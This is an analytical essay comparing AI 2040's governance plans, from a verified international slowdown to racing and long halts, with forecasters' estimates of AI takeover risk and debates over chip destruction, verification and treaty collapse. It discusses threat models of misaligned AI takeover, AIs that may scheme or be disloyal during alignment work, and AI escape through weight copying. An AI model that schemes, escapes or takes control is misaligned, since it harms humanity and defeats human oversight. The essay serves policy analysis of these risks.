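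The authors call Plan C "better than Plan D, but still a bad plan". They doubt that a few months would be enough, because the safety teams would be understaffed, rushed and inclined to overrate their own results. In the supplement that compares the plans, Lifland distinguishes two versions. In Plan C, the leading company slows down for at least a month without domestic regulation. In C+, regulation slows the American companies for at least two months, helped by measures such as export controls on chips, and nobody sabotages China. C+ is much more modest than domestic regulation as a first step towards Plan A, because that first step would require a long slowdown.

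The case for Plan C depends heavily on when the month comes. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, argues that companies should use their lead at the last possible moment, when they can do alignment research with AIs on the brink of superintelligence. *AI 2040* estimates that top-expert-dominating AI would make research on AI software 250 times faster than it is today. If alignment research sped up as much, a month would contain about 21 years of research at today's pace. Such a speedup is very uncertain, because experiments take time, people would have to decide which results to believe, and the researchers would be the same AIs whose loyalty was in doubt.

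The leading company may not have a month's lead to use. AI 2027 assumed that it would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals. Timewell notes that when the authors graded their predictions, the real gap was closer to zero to two months. A later AI Futures Project scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, gives OpenBrain two strong competitors, each only one month behind. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic to end up with a lead of less than a month. With a lead this small, a company could use all of it just to meet the definition of Plan C.

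Alexander partly answers this by imagining that the leading companies that take alignment seriously would pause together, so their joint lead over the nearest company that doesn't is what matters. Two such companies might have a joint lead of two months. But each would have to trust the other not to keep developing AI in secret, when doing so would be more valuable than ever. Regulation would make that easier by binding every American company at once, leaving only foreign competitors to worry about. That is probably the main reason to prefer C+, and it makes the lead over China more important than the lead over other American companies.

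Plan C also leaves open what the winner does after spending its lead. According to CA23, Anthropic's behaviour suggests that it intends to race to the most capable AI it can control, pause to work on alignment, then finish the intelligence explosion and gamble on a "pivotal act". A pivotal act is a drastic step by one actor that removes the danger from everyone else's AI. CA23 calls the strategy deeply flawed, but says it is one of the very few that anyone has laid out in full and might be the best one if the risk of misalignment were negligible.

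In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) objects that he thinks Plan C amounts to the openly nationalist case for racing. Both say that powerful AI is dangerous and that "we are the good guys", so the good guys should hurry and build it first. This is a little unfair to Alexander's motives, because he wants a global pause and keeps Plan C for a world that fails to get one, but it is a much stronger criticism of the plan itself. Unlike most fallbacks, Plan C causes problems before anyone needs it. It works only if somebody careful is in the lead when the time comes, so a careful company has to race now to keep the option open, and its racing makes the others hurry.

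Even so, AI 2040's alignment roadmap, a supplement and self-described very rough draft, sets out what a responsible company should concentrate on in a Plan C world, as *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* explains. That focus makes sense, since a company can't sign a treaty and has to plan for the possibility that governments won't either. But Plan C is a fallback only if governments fail to reach an agreement. If Plan A collapsed after several years, the companies would be roughly level, and none would have the lead that Plan C relies on.

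### Plan D: race

Under Plan D, companies go through the intelligence explosion at nearly full speed and devote at least 1% of their resources to safety. Anything less counts as Plan E. The president promises light regulation to put innovation first. The companies automate AI research and race one another, and call this "responsible scaling". They publish long documents describing each model and brief officials and outside auditors. The policy towards China is to reach superintelligence first.

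AI 2040 estimates how much faster than today AI software research would run during the explosion. The automated coder arrives in early 2030, when research is 5 times faster. By the middle of the year it is 25 times faster, and by late 2030 AI at top-expert level has raised that to 250 times. AIs vastly better than any human researcher raise it to 2,000 times before the year ends. Superintelligence arrives in early 2031, when research is 10,000 times faster. The story then continues as the race ending of AI 2027.

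The authors call this plan "atrocious". They don't expect companies to keep control of their AIs in such a fast explosion. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo adds that people wouldn't understand such unfamiliar systems or the work they did. One of the six authors disagrees and puts the chance of losing control at about 40%. This is presumably Greenblatt, who is the most optimistic of them about Plan D.

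The plan would still be dangerous if the AIs were obedient. The AI Futures Project imagines them presenting the small group in charge with options, some of which would in effect mean taking over the world. The authors doubt that a chief executive or a president would resist. They also think the risk of a world war is too high, because China, Russia, India, Europe and Brazil would eventually realise what America was about to do and fear economic and military domination. This weakens the national security argument for racing, because America's rivals would have more reason to try their own version of Plan B on American datacenters as America came closer to winning.

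Plan D requires no decision, so no government would need it as a fallback. In practice, it may be a fallback for employees of an AI company. Greenblatt describes a small team in that position that tries to get useful safety research out of the AIs it has and prepares to hand the rest of the work to AIs that are plausibly safe.

### Lifland's comparison

Lifland compares the plans in a supplement, *Comparing Possible Plans*, and Timewell reports Lifland's figures. These are his median estimates across different ways of carrying out each plan, assuming the attempt starts in early 2029. Takeoff means the period from the automated coder to AI capable of taking over.

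| Plan | Length of takeoff | Chance of avoiding misaligned takeover | Chance of a great future |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | About 6 years | 72% | 42% |
| B: sabotage China | About 3 years (armed) or 2 years (cyber only) | 50% | 25% |
| C+: domestic regulation | About 1.5 years | 45% | 25% |
| C: spend the lead | About 1.1 years | 40% | 20% |
| D: race | About 1 year | 25% | 10% |

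Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, but he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. Readers can still use the numbers to work out what he thinks makes one plan better than another.

Plan A's takeoff is six times as long as Plan D's, but the gap in safety work is far larger. Lifland expects Plan A to put 100 billion H100-equivalent-years of compute into safety, 200,000 times the 500,000 under Plan D. (One H100-equivalent-year is one such chip running for a year.) Plan A also has a million years of safety researchers' work, against 200. Little of this gap comes from the extra time. Most comes from building far more chips and giving safety a much larger share of them. Yet in his estimates the extra work raises the chance of avoiding a takeover only from 25% to 72%, so Lifland evidently expects steeply diminishing returns or thinks that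 much of the danger lies in problems more research wouldn't solve.

The length of takeoff is also a poor guide to takeover risk lower down the table. Plan C lasts about five weeks longer than Plan D but is 15 points better at avoiding a takeover. The timing of those weeks could explain some of the gap. The company's general caution may explain some too, because a company willing to stop for a month at the most profitable moment in its history is probably more careful in other ways. If so, forcing a careless company to pause for five weeks would gain less than 15 points. The same caveat applies to Plan A, since people are already more worried in a world where Washington and Beijing both want a deal than in one where they race.

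Avoiding a takeover isn't enough for a great future, because people could still end up with a dictatorship or a war. If a great future requires avoiding a takeover, Lifland's figures imply that a world that avoids one under Plan A has a 58% chance of turning out great (42 divided by 72). The same calculation gives 56% for C+, 50% for B and C, and 40% for D. So Plan A is about 2.9 times as likely as Plan D to avoid a takeover, and about 1.5 times as likely to lead to a great future if a takeover is avoided. In Lifland's estimates, at least, little of Plan A's advantage comes from reducing concentration of power.

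By the same figures, Plans B and C+ each have a 25% chance of a great future, even though sabotage gives Plan B a longer takeoff and a slightly better chance of keeping control of the AIs. The risk of war and the power of whoever runs the merged project cancel out what America gains by attacking China. A president who had given up on an agreement could do as well by regulating American companies and leaving China's datacenters alone.

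### How far the authors disagree

The six authors disagree widely about the risk of Plan C. Larsen and Kokotajlo put the chance of a misaligned takeover under it at roughly 70%, Lifland and Dean at about even, Halstead at about a third, and Greenblatt at about 20%. Lifland's table implies 60%, perhaps because it covers a wider range of ways to carry out the plan. Estimates for Plan D also vary widely. Kokotajlo puts the chance of avoiding a takeover at 10%, and Greenblatt puts it at 55%.

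They agree much more closely about Plan A, with individual estimates of the chance of avoiding a takeover ranging from 70% to 81%. Greenblatt is optimistic about the other plans, so by his estimates Plan A can improve on them by less. The table below uses the range for all the authors in place of Kokotajlo's and Greenblatt's own estimates of Plan A.

| Chance of avoiding misaligned takeover | Plan A | Plan C | Plan D |
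|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 70–81% | About 30% | 10% |
| Lifland | 72% | 40–50% | 25% |
| Greenblatt | 70–81% | About 80% | 55% |

Kokotajlo's estimates put the risk of AI takeover at least 40 percentage points lower under Plan A than under Plan C, while Greenblatt's range from one point lower to ten points higher. Takeover is the danger that the authors worry about most, and Greenblatt, the most optimistic of them, may see no advantage in an international agreement over a leading company that uses its lead well. The estimates may not be strictly comparable, since the authors could have had different versions of the plans in mind. Greenblatt's 2025 estimate of a 7% takeover risk under a ten-year Plan A would put Plan A 13 points ahead of Plan C.

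The order still holds when the plans are ranked by their chance of a great future. Applying Lifland's ratios to Greenblatt's odds of avoiding a takeover gives Plan A a 41% to 47% chance, Plan C 40% and Plan D 22%. Plan D stays far behind, so the case against racing doesn't depend on pessimism about alignment. Plan A's lead over Plan C shrinks from 22 points to between one and seven, and in most of that range the lead comes from Plan A's smaller risk of dictatorship and war. Ranking Plan B this way would require Greenblatt's odds of avoiding a takeover under that plan.

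The difficulty of alignment therefore matters much more to the choice between Plans A and C than to the choice between Plans A and D. A reader who thinks, like Kokotajlo, that a few months of hurried research would probably fail should want an agreement, even one with serious drawbacks. A reader who shares Greenblatt's optimism needs another reason to accept inspectors, published research and a decade of controls, and the best one is distrust of whoever would be in charge when the lead ran out.

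## Plan S and other plans that may be as good

Plan A's advantage over Plan S, the shutdown of frontier development, is much smaller than its advantage over the race. Lifland calls Plan S a big improvement on Plans B, C and D but still ranks it below Plan A. Larsen lists Plan S among several plans that might be as good as Plan A. The others are international limits on chips, a single international project to build frontier AI, and a version of Plan A that starts with a long domestic slowdown.

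### What stops and what keeps running

Under Plan S, nobody trains a more capable model than the best existing ones. The halt lasts at least a few years and ends when some condition is met, rather than on a set date. Existing models keep running. In the scenario's version, governments also let chip factories keep expanding, slowly and under heavy regulation, and demand for chips is lower because AI has stopped improving.

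*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft by four researchers at MIRI (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), comes closest to a legal text. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the size of training runs and track AI chips to check that nobody exceeds the cap. People would keep access to current, beneficial uses of AI. The halt would last until development could continue without risking extinction, war or catastrophic misuse.

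Plan A begins in much the same way, but it lets companies train again about a year later.

How much the two plans differ after that depends on Plan S's condition for resuming. Larsen mentions progress on alignment, lie detectors, human uploads (copies of people's minds running on computers) and enhanced human intelligence. Progress on alignment might take a few years, while enhancing human intelligence could take several decades. Lifland says the version he and his colleagues like best would halt progress for at least three to five years, then move to top-expert AI and eventually superintelligence much more slowly than Plan A. The Lightcone contributor who has seen better plans than Plan A apparently favours a halt of more than 25 years. If the halt is short, Plan S is close to Plan A with a longer first year. Alexander puts both in a single category, a global pause that he hopes would last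 decades.

### The attraction of a simple rule

Lifland grants that Plan S has one clear advantage, because its first phase is simpler and so harder to get wrong. Officials have to stop people from training new models, but they don't have to judge whether each new model is safe. Under Plan A, they have to make that judgement repeatedly for years, across dozens of companies.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement wrote a short story about how this might go. India's leading company publishes a paper on training data that makes its AI smoother to use, and a lenient regulator approves it. Academics sense that the model has also become smarter, though the standard tests don't show it. The American agency responsible has 200 staff, 50 of whom joined because they worry about an ocean datacenter's effect on fish. By the time the agency makes any progress with India, one European and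 two American companies have copied the method. A month later, new tests suggest that models trained this way may be more inclined to scheme. The president now has to persuade other governments to give up a technique that everyone uses, while they are all arguing about something else.

The commenter doubts that this sort of regulation could slow progress on algorithms by more than half. The story is fiction, like AI 2040, and it applies the authors' own test to a part of their plan that the scenario covers briefly. It depicts the failure Kokotajlo considers most likely, in which regulators approve a dangerous AI.

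A halt might also need less surveillance. In a discussion titled *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a defender of Plan A argues that Plan S is the only alternative with a serious claim to less frightening surveillance. That seems right as long as the frozen models are too weak to need much monitoring. Plan A, by contrast, has to monitor how people use AIs as capable as the best human experts.

### Whether a halt would collapse

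AI 2040's main argument against Plan S is that a halt will eventually collapse, and the race will then restart with less of the safety work done than under Plan A. Alignment research will advance less during a halt because researchers won't have stronger models to study or to help them.

Lifland puts the chance that an international agreement declines within five years at 35% to 40%, with wide error bars. About half of that is the chance that it dissolves, and the rest is that it formally continues but stops working well. He doesn't say how the risk changes later. If it stayed constant, the agreement would have a 36% to 42% chance of lasting ten years and an 8% to 12% chance of lasting 25. It would then be very unlikely to last through a halt of several decades, and it would probably also decline before the end of Plan A, which needs about ten years.

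The risk probably wouldn't stay constant. Governments might get used to the agreement, and people who knew about hidden chips would have more time to come forward. One supporter of a long halt expects the world to become more peaceful by default. They would feel much better about restarting AI if America and China were on the same terms in 2126 as France and Germany are now. But France and Germany became friends after a world war, so their example doesn't clearly support the expectation of peace by default.

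Another supporter points to human cloning, which the world has largely left alone, and more hesitantly to nuclear power, to show that societies can refuse a technology for decades. But a cloned human gives a country no advantage in war, and many countries went on building reactors. Superintelligence would tempt governments far more. Another commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argues that both countries could always gain power by building a stronger AI than the agreement permits. If they feared AI more, they would agree on a lower limit, but each would still be tempted to exceed it. The reply was that countries sometimes keep their word even when they would gain by cheating.

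That temptation exists under both plans, but Lifland guesses that Plan S is more likely to collapse, because better AIs under Plan A could invent technologies that help to hold an agreement together. He isn't confident, since progress in AI could also destabilise it. According to thezvi, the authors also think people need to see progress and receive some of the benefits. A halt would still leave some benefits, because businesses have barely begun to use the AI they have. One commenter would let them spend the next 50 to 100 years putting it to use.

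Those who favour a halt reply that "train nothing new" is a line everyone can recognise. Once governments cross it, they have to negotiate a number for every later limit. The reward for cheating also grows as AI improves. A government that broke out of Plan A during its pause might be only two months from superintelligence, much closer than one that broke out of a halt. Either plan could prove more durable, because neither side has much evidence. Lifland's guess relies on technologies that don't exist yet, and his critics argue only from incentives.

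### Whether alignment research needs stronger models

Lifland thinks that, for a given amount of time, it is better to let AI improve, provided that people can be highly confident of safety. Researchers can then get useful work out of the AIs and study systems closer to the ones they fear. If the agreement dissolved after three years, people under Plan A would have had three years of help with alignment and decision-making from AIs that kept improving. Under Plan S, they would still be better off than if they had raced, but mainly because they had gained time.

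Nate Soares of MIRI doesn't think the extra help is worth having. In a response quoted by thezvi, he says that people working with AIs on alignment would probably converge on wrong answers. He thinks the honest answer is probably that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and that people would push ahead instead of listening. He does see one good use for Plan A, which is that it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S. AI 2040 ranks Plan S second, and Soares thinks it has a chance of working.

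One supporter of a halt argues that the things current models do well, or will soon do well, aren't what holds back alignment research, especially the exceptional work that brings a solution much closer. METR's estimate that AI already speeds up AI research is evidence against the broadest version of this claim. The narrower claim about alignment could still be true, because a company can measure whether a model has become more capable far more easily than whether a theory of alignment is correct. Another commenter would stop everyone except the theorists, who need almost no compute. On that view, more chips bring the danger closer without helping the people who might solve the problem.

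Lifland's premise also depends on people being able to scale AI safely. A critic expects that across several years and dozens of companies, somebody will fail to use the best available safeguards. Commenting under the AI Futures Project's announcement, a defender of Plan A gave the natural answer, that if guards and monitoring don't work on AI at the level of top experts, the world should pause at whatever lower level they do work. If that turns out to be today's level, Plan A becomes the same as Plan S.

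### Smarter people first

Some supporters of a long halt want to use it to make people more intelligent. One told the authors that they seem to prefer Plan A partly because they can't see what humanity would do differently with more time. This commenter's answer is enhancement. The commenter thinks alignment may be further from today's researchers than the Moon landing was from the ancient Greeks, in which case making people smarter might help more than giving them better tools.

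The Plan S branch leaves out human enhancement, partly because the subject provokes people and partly because the branch's author doubts it is as important as its supporters think. He lists other ways the world could become better prepared, such as putting the burden of proof on developers, improving public debate and spreading reliable lie detectors. Enhanced people might also build superintelligence faster. He points out that many of the people racing towards it now are very intelligent, which does not suggest that intelligence makes people cautious. The commenter replied that most enhanced people would probably want to stop the few who raced.

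Timing is a bigger problem for the proposal. A researcher in the discussion who is starting an organisation to work on adult enhancement says it looks much harder than editing embryos. He thinks embryo editing is quite likely to work within a couple of decades, but the children would need about twenty more years to become researchers. The branch's author thinks raising everyone's intelligence by a large amount would take at least 40 years, even if everything moved extremely quickly. At Lifland's rate of decline, an agreement would have only a 2% or 3% chance of lasting that long. The estimate is crude, but it shows that this version of Plan S needs governments to make a halt far more durable than Lifland expects. Those who want enhancement first therefore need a way to keep AI from advancing quickly even if the agreement fails.

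### Dismantling the chip supply chain

One commenter proposed that, as part of the agreement, America, its allies and China destroy a large share of existing AI chips. They would also destroy the advanced chip factories, the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and the equipment for making those machines. The engineering teams would be dispersed so that their shared knowledge faded. If the agreement then broke down, countries racing at full speed would still need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train a leading model. Governments could use those years to negotiate again.

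This challenges the last step of AI 2040's argument. A race that restarts with little safety work done is much less frightening if it restarts slowly. Larsen estimated for Plan B that cutting research compute to a tenth would make an intelligence explosion about six times slower. If a second tenfold cut had the same effect, an explosion that would have taken a year would take about 36 years with 1% of the compute. That extrapolation is shaky, but it helps explain why the idea appeals to people who expect agreements to fail.

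By the same reasoning, the scenario's version of Plan S contains a mistake, because it lets chip factories expand during the halt. The world could end the halt with more and better chips than before, and then go through a faster explosion. A commenter who noticed this thought it might make the whole plan harmful, and would also ban research into more efficient chips.

China's attempt to build its own EUV machine suggests how long rebuilding would take. China began around 2019 and, according to a Reuters report that another commenter cites, had a prototype by 2025 with help from former engineers of ASML, the Dutch company that makes these machines. The prototype had not yet made a working chip, and the official target for that was 2028. That would be about nine years, with state money, experienced staff and a functioning world market for parts. A general dismantling would eliminate that market,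 so a decade or more seems believable.

Kokotajlo answered that the proposal is a variant of Plan S and "plausibly as good or better than Plan A, not sure". He worries that a covert project with 100,000 hidden chips might gain a lot in a world without chip factories, whereas under Plan A it would gain little because the world's legal stock is so large. He imagines a 2040 in which talks on restarting AI are still making no progress, while the covert project has made its algorithms 10 or 100 times more efficient and is a few years from automating AI research.

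The numbers support him. If each chip were about as powerful as an H100, 100,000 hidden chips would be 0.04% of the roughly 280 million H100-equivalents that Plan A's early declaration thresholds imply. If governments destroyed 99% of that total, the hidden chips would be about 3.5% of what remained. Under Plan A in 2034, they would be one part in 600,000 of the total.

The commenter wasn't persuaded, arguing that governments frightened enough to blow up their own lithography machines would be unlikely to start a covert project. Anyone who did would have a better than 70% chance of being discovered by spies and then bombed. The commenter also believes that most AI chips fail after about five years of use, so a project that couldn't buy replacements would lose most of its compute well before 2040. Even if a project succeeded, the world would have few robots and little compute for its AI to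 use. Under Plan A, by contrast, a secretly built superintelligence could seize a small part of an enormous stock of both.

That last reply is the strongest, because it applies even if the project stays hidden. The claim about chips wearing out matters almost as much and should be fairly easy to check, but nobody in the exchange gave evidence for it.

The economic cost is harder to dismiss. The commenter thinks the effects outside the AI industry would be modest and that the stock market would fall at most about twice as far as under Plan A. But advanced chip factories also make the processors in phones and laptops. A similar proposal in the discussion would return new hardware to roughly the level of 2005, and its proponent admits that this would be politically much harder than shutting down AI alone. Another participant objected that delaying enormous growth by a century must cost investors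 more than twice as much as delaying it by ten years. The public would also lose most of the boom that funds Plan A's citizen's dividend.

### Limiting chips and letting algorithms improve

Larsen describes GPU arms control as an agreement in which countries limit either their stock of GPUs (graphics processing units, the main kind of AI chip) or the flow of new ones, much as earlier treaties limited weapons. A limit on stock would cap how many chips a country may own, and a limit on flow would cap how many it may add each year. Countries would not have to dismantle anything, and a limit on flow would leave existing datacenters alone.

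The Lightcone contributor wants to build Plan A around such limits. In his variant, Plan A*, governments keep many of Plan A's other measures but heavily restrict the supply of compute, and they expect algorithms to keep improving, but more slowly. He thinks this alone could gain 15 to 30 years in many possible worlds. Another participant counted Plan A* among about five plans that can compete with Plan A.

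This reverses Plan A's preference for more chips over better algorithms. Tom Davidson, a researcher who has criticised the scenario, calls Plan A's extra chips "dry tinder" because companies could quickly redirect them to AI research if the regulations failed. Larsen accepts that limiting compute would address this risk and says it would also be easier to enforce, since a chip factory is easier to inspect than a research programme.

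In exchange, the variant gives up reversibility, because fifteen years of better algorithms would be permanent and would help covert projects as much as legal ones. It would also leave less compute for safety research, which Plan A supplies in huge quantities, and fewer goods and services to share out. Whether the trade is worth making depends on what would remain if an agreement failed. Plan A relies on governments actually destroying their datacenters at that point, whereas under arms control they would never have built them. A government that doubts it would go through with the destruction in a crisis should prefer arms control.

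### A CERN for AI

A CERN for AI would be a single international project to develop frontier AI, and governments would keep every other project well behind it. The model is CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments run together because none of them wanted to build its giant particle accelerators alone.

Compared with Plan A, this would remove most of the competition at the frontier. If its researchers were worried, a single project could stop without losing ground to a rival. Inspectors would also have far fewer places to watch. A commenter who opposes a pause similarly argues against spreading the technology, because two leading companies are easier to control than a dozen on three continents.

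The drawback is that whoever ran the project would control the only frontier AI in the world. Plan A spreads advanced AI among dozens of companies to avoid this. An international board might restrain its members better than the American committee in AI 2027 did, since Washington and Beijing would each be watching for a coup by the other. But the two governments could also agree to share control and exclude everybody else. A single project would also have only one approach to alignment, so a mistake that a competitor might have noticed could go uncorrected. The case for a single project is strongest for readers who fear misaligned AI much more than dictatorship.

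### A bill in Congress

thezvi reports that the authors also consider Plan S hard to win support for. Its supporters think the opposite. A commenter on *What's the plan for Plan A legislation* says recent political momentum points much more towards Plan S, and finds Plan A's handover to AIs in little more than a decade abhorrent. The reply was that no ban can last for millennia, and that the race after it might be against a stronger China.

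The clearest sign of that momentum is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason magazine argued in November that the bill would criminalise AI already in use. If so, it would be stricter than Plan S, which leaves existing models running. The bill would also apply only in the United States, so without an international agreement it would not stop Chinese companies.

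Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. In November, Casar said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, would be a priority in the next Congress. In early December, Sanders again called for a pause and a ban. A bill with two prominent sponsors shows that politicians can explain a halt to voters in one sentence, which no one can do with Plan A, but it is weak evidence that a majority would vote for a halt.

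### How long an agreement lasts and how hard alignment is

Raymond Arnold of Lightcone has argued that the choice among these plans depends heavily on how long an agreement would hold. The choice also depends on whether a few years of work with expert-level AIs would be enough to solve alignment, which is part of the disagreement with Soares.

| | A few years with expert-level AIs would solve alignment | Alignment is much harder than that |
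|---|---|---|
| **The agreement lasts for decades** | Nearly a tie between Plans A and S | Plan S, with a long halt |
| **The agreement lasts only for years** | Plan A | A halt that also cuts the supply of chips |

Plan A is clearly best in only one of the four cases, where there is little time but AIs can make good use of it, which is roughly what its authors expect. If an agreement would last and alignment is manageable, Plan A brings the benefits sooner, but Plan S leaves more room for mistakes. Lifland says he would rate the two plans close together, with Plan S possibly ahead, if there were very little risk of decline. Even then, he would want to reach superintelligence within 30 to 100 years because other dangers would remain in the meantime.

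If alignment is very hard, following Plan A means using the agreement to build AIs that people can't make safe. A long halt is better if it can last. If it can't, every plan does badly, but cutting the supply of chips at least slows AI development after the halt ends. Someone who agrees with Lifland that agreements are fragile can therefore still reject Plan A. MIRI's disagreement with AI 2040 is more about how hard alignment is than about how long an agreement would last.

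Because both plans start with a halt, a government could begin without settling either question. It could raise the limit later if the evidence on alignment looked good. A government that had allowed expert-level AI would find it much harder to go back. But at Lifland's rate, each further year of the halt carries an 8% to 10% chance that the agreement declines before researchers get any help from better models.

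## If the agreement breaks down or someone cheats

Plan A could collapse, just as a halt could, and its authors don't assume it will hold. One team member, replying to a sceptical reader of thezvi's post, gave about a 50% chance that the deal dissolves or badly degrades before 2040. The same person gave a secret AI programme on hidden chips about a 10% chance of reaching top-expert level undetected by then.

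The AI Futures Project has published a supplement on each danger, *Deal Decline* and *Covert AI Projects*. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* cites the project's own estimate of a roughly 48% chance that the agreement collapses or becomes seriously impaired within ten years. If that estimate is right, governments would need Plan A's fallbacks about half the time.

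### When a breakdown would come

Lifland estimates a 35% to 40% chance of decline within five years and a 48% chance within ten, which suggests that the authors expect most of the danger early. An agreement that survived its first five years would have an 80% to 87% chance of surviving the next five. If the risk stayed at that lower level, a halt of several decades would be less hopeless than a constant rate from the start would suggest. *Plan A by AI 2040* gives a reason to expect later years to be safer. In its scenario, agreements become more stable once lie detectors work on people, because a government that meant to cheat would need an excuse for refusing the test.

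The timing is still a problem for the plan. By these figures, about three-quarters of breakdowns within ten years would come in the first five, roughly 2029 to 2034. The pause at expert level, when AIs are supposed to do most of the alignment research, begins only in 2035. A typical failed agreement would therefore have provided some time and a great many chips, but would have ended before most of the research was done.

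A dispute could end the agreement even if no one cheats. *AI 2040: Is It Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A is only half a deal, because it explains at length how governments would see what everyone's chips are doing but gives them no procedures for making decisions. If Washington wanted to raise the limit on AI and Beijing didn't, they would have to improvise.

### What the precedents suggest

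Alexander's two examples of agreements that didn't last, New START and the Iran nuclear deal, also show how agreements end. New START expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) lists Russia's war in Ukraine among the main obstacles to extending it, along with American fears that the permitted arsenal was too small now that China was building up its own. Kroenig and Marine's *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control* (2026) points out that the treaty's end left nuclear arsenals without enforceable limits for the first time since the 1970s.

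One of those obstacles was an unrelated war, and the other was a country outside the treaty. Plan A would be exposed to the first risk, since a crisis over Taiwan could wreck relations between Washington and Beijing regardless of what inspectors found. It reduces the second risk by including most of the world, but it also helps more countries become AI powers, and their ambitions could upset a balance designed for two countries.

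A new American president withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, although international inspectors kept reporting that Iran was complying. Plan A has to survive the American elections of 2032 and 2036, and good verification alone wouldn't be enough.

In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox published, Kokotajlo argues that each government has a selfish reason for restraint because its own AIs might turn on the country or make its president a dictator, which its nuclear missiles are very unlikely to do. He prefers to compare Plan A to the Second World War, when American and Soviet officials coordinated constantly even though they had recently been enemies and were still spying on each other. But that alliance barely outlived the war. An agreement on AI might hold for as long as both governments feared AI more than each other, and several years of safe and profitable AI could weaken that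 fear.

### Why a resumed race would be faster

If Plan A lapsed, the extra chips would already exist, whereas countries leaving an arms treaty still have to build the extra weapons. This is why Kokotajlo fears a race with ten or a hundred times as much compute. The project has estimated how much difference compute makes.

Plan A takes its estimate that a tenfold cut in research compute makes takeoff six times longer from *How much slower does takeoff go with 10x less compute*. In the model, progress initially slows tenfold because a company can train models, run experiments and operate AI researchers at only a tenth of the previous rate. Progress then partly recovers as the company finds better software, which lets it do more with the remaining chips. If better software were extremely hard to find, the slowdown would stay close to tenfold.

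The model was built for cuts in compute. If we assume the relation also holds in reverse, ten times more compute would make takeoff six times faster. A takeoff that would have lasted a year would then last two months, or between about six weeks and three and a half months across the estimate's 80% range of 3.5 to 8 times faster.

In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026), Davidson makes a similar calculation with the scenario's own growth rates and a factor of five. In the scenario, compute grows about fivefold a year until 2033 and more slowly afterwards, so it increases about 100-fold by the start of 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040.

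| Compute, compared with 2030 | Date in the scenario | Length of a one-year takeoff, with a factor of 5 | With a factor of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | Mid-2031 | 10 weeks | 2 months |
| 100 times | Early 2033 | 15 days | 10 days |
| 10,000 times | 2040 | 14 hours | 7 hours |

The bottom row is hard to believe. A commenter on Davidson's essay objected that some steps take a fixed amount of time. If an experiment needs a week to produce a result, more chips won't produce it sooner. A takeoff that required ten such experiments in a row would last at least ten weeks. But even ten weeks is only a fifth of the time governments would have had without the deal, so Davidson's worry still holds if his numbers need a large correction.

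Another commenter thinks today's AIs learn difficult new skills too slowly to set off an intelligence explosion, but still objects to the extra chips. If a person or an AI later found a method that could set one off, a vast stock of hardware would already be available to run it.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

Destroying the new datacenters would return the world to roughly its position before the deal. To allow this, America builds almost all of its datacenters in Mongolia, where China can reach them, and China builds in Canada, where America can. Each side's chips also need regular encrypted "continue" messages from the other side. If China catches America breaking the agreement, it stops sending the messages and destroys the buildings, and America can do the same to China. The sites are remote so that a government could destroy them without bloodshed instead of starting a world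 war, according to the notes to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

Each country also keeps some compute in storage, where the threat of destruction doesn't apply. According to Davidson, the stored amounts match what countries owned before the deal, with 80% in America, 8% in China and 12% elsewhere. Destroying all other compute would raise America's advantage over China from less than two to one back to ten to one.

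Governments can't take back published research in the same way. Some software, such as a huge library of training tasks or code tailored to particular chips, is harder to pass on, but a new model design fits in a paper. Davidson points out that companies are still allowed to research new algorithms and must publish them, including any that the Consortium then forbids them to use. A government that broke the agreement could try all the forbidden techniques at once. Destruction would restore the old balance of chips, but everyone would still have the new algorithms.

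In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described a related idea, which they called mutual assured AI malfunction. They wrote that a country that bids for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage it, perhaps by degrading its training runs or damaging its datacenters. Commenting on the launch announcement, Hendrycks complained that the scenario didn't mention this work, although he had recently told the authors about it, and said that in any other context the omission would be plagiarism. The ideas are close enough that the authors should have cited the earlier work.

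Plan A differs from the 2025 proposal, which relies on threats that countries can make without an agreement. The 2025 proposal argued that the world was already approaching a standoff based on such threats. Under Plan A, governments agree to make their own datacenters easy to destroy. This makes an attack easier to carry out but less attractive, because the attacker expects to lose its own datacenters too.

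### Whether a government would carry out the threat

Davidson doubts that the rival would notice a violation quickly enough. If detection took several days, the intelligence explosion might be over, or the cheating government might have copied its best models and discoveries before losing the hardware. Astral Codex Ten describes connections so slow that copying a model's weights over the network would take decades. That should stop an escaping AI or an ordinary thief, but a government with years to prepare might tamper with the safeguards. The government could also use millions of expert-level AIs to look for flaws in the verification system, so Davidson wants AIs everywhere to refuse such work.

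The rival would then have to act before the cheat could protect its chips. Davidson imagines the cheat secretly disabling the chips' shutdown mechanism in advance, then disrupting the rival's armed forces and flying in troops to defend the datacenters. He suggests keeping each country's forces far from its own sites. If a third power such as Europe caught up and had some datacenters near America and others near China, America couldn't destroy all of them alone. It would have to trust China to help, and China might have joined Europe in cheating.

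Davidson worries most about whether anyone would carry out the threat to destroy datacenters. In nuclear deterrence, each side refrains from attacking because it fears retaliation. Under Plan A, that fear would discourage China from destroying American datacenters after America had cheated, which is when the plan needs China to act. If China did nothing, it would enter the race with a little over half of America's compute. If it carried out the threat, it would lose its own new datacenters and be left with a tenth, against a rival that might already have a better model. Carrying out the threat makes sense only if Chinese leaders still believe that a fast intelligence explosion would probably be a disaster for everyone, including them.

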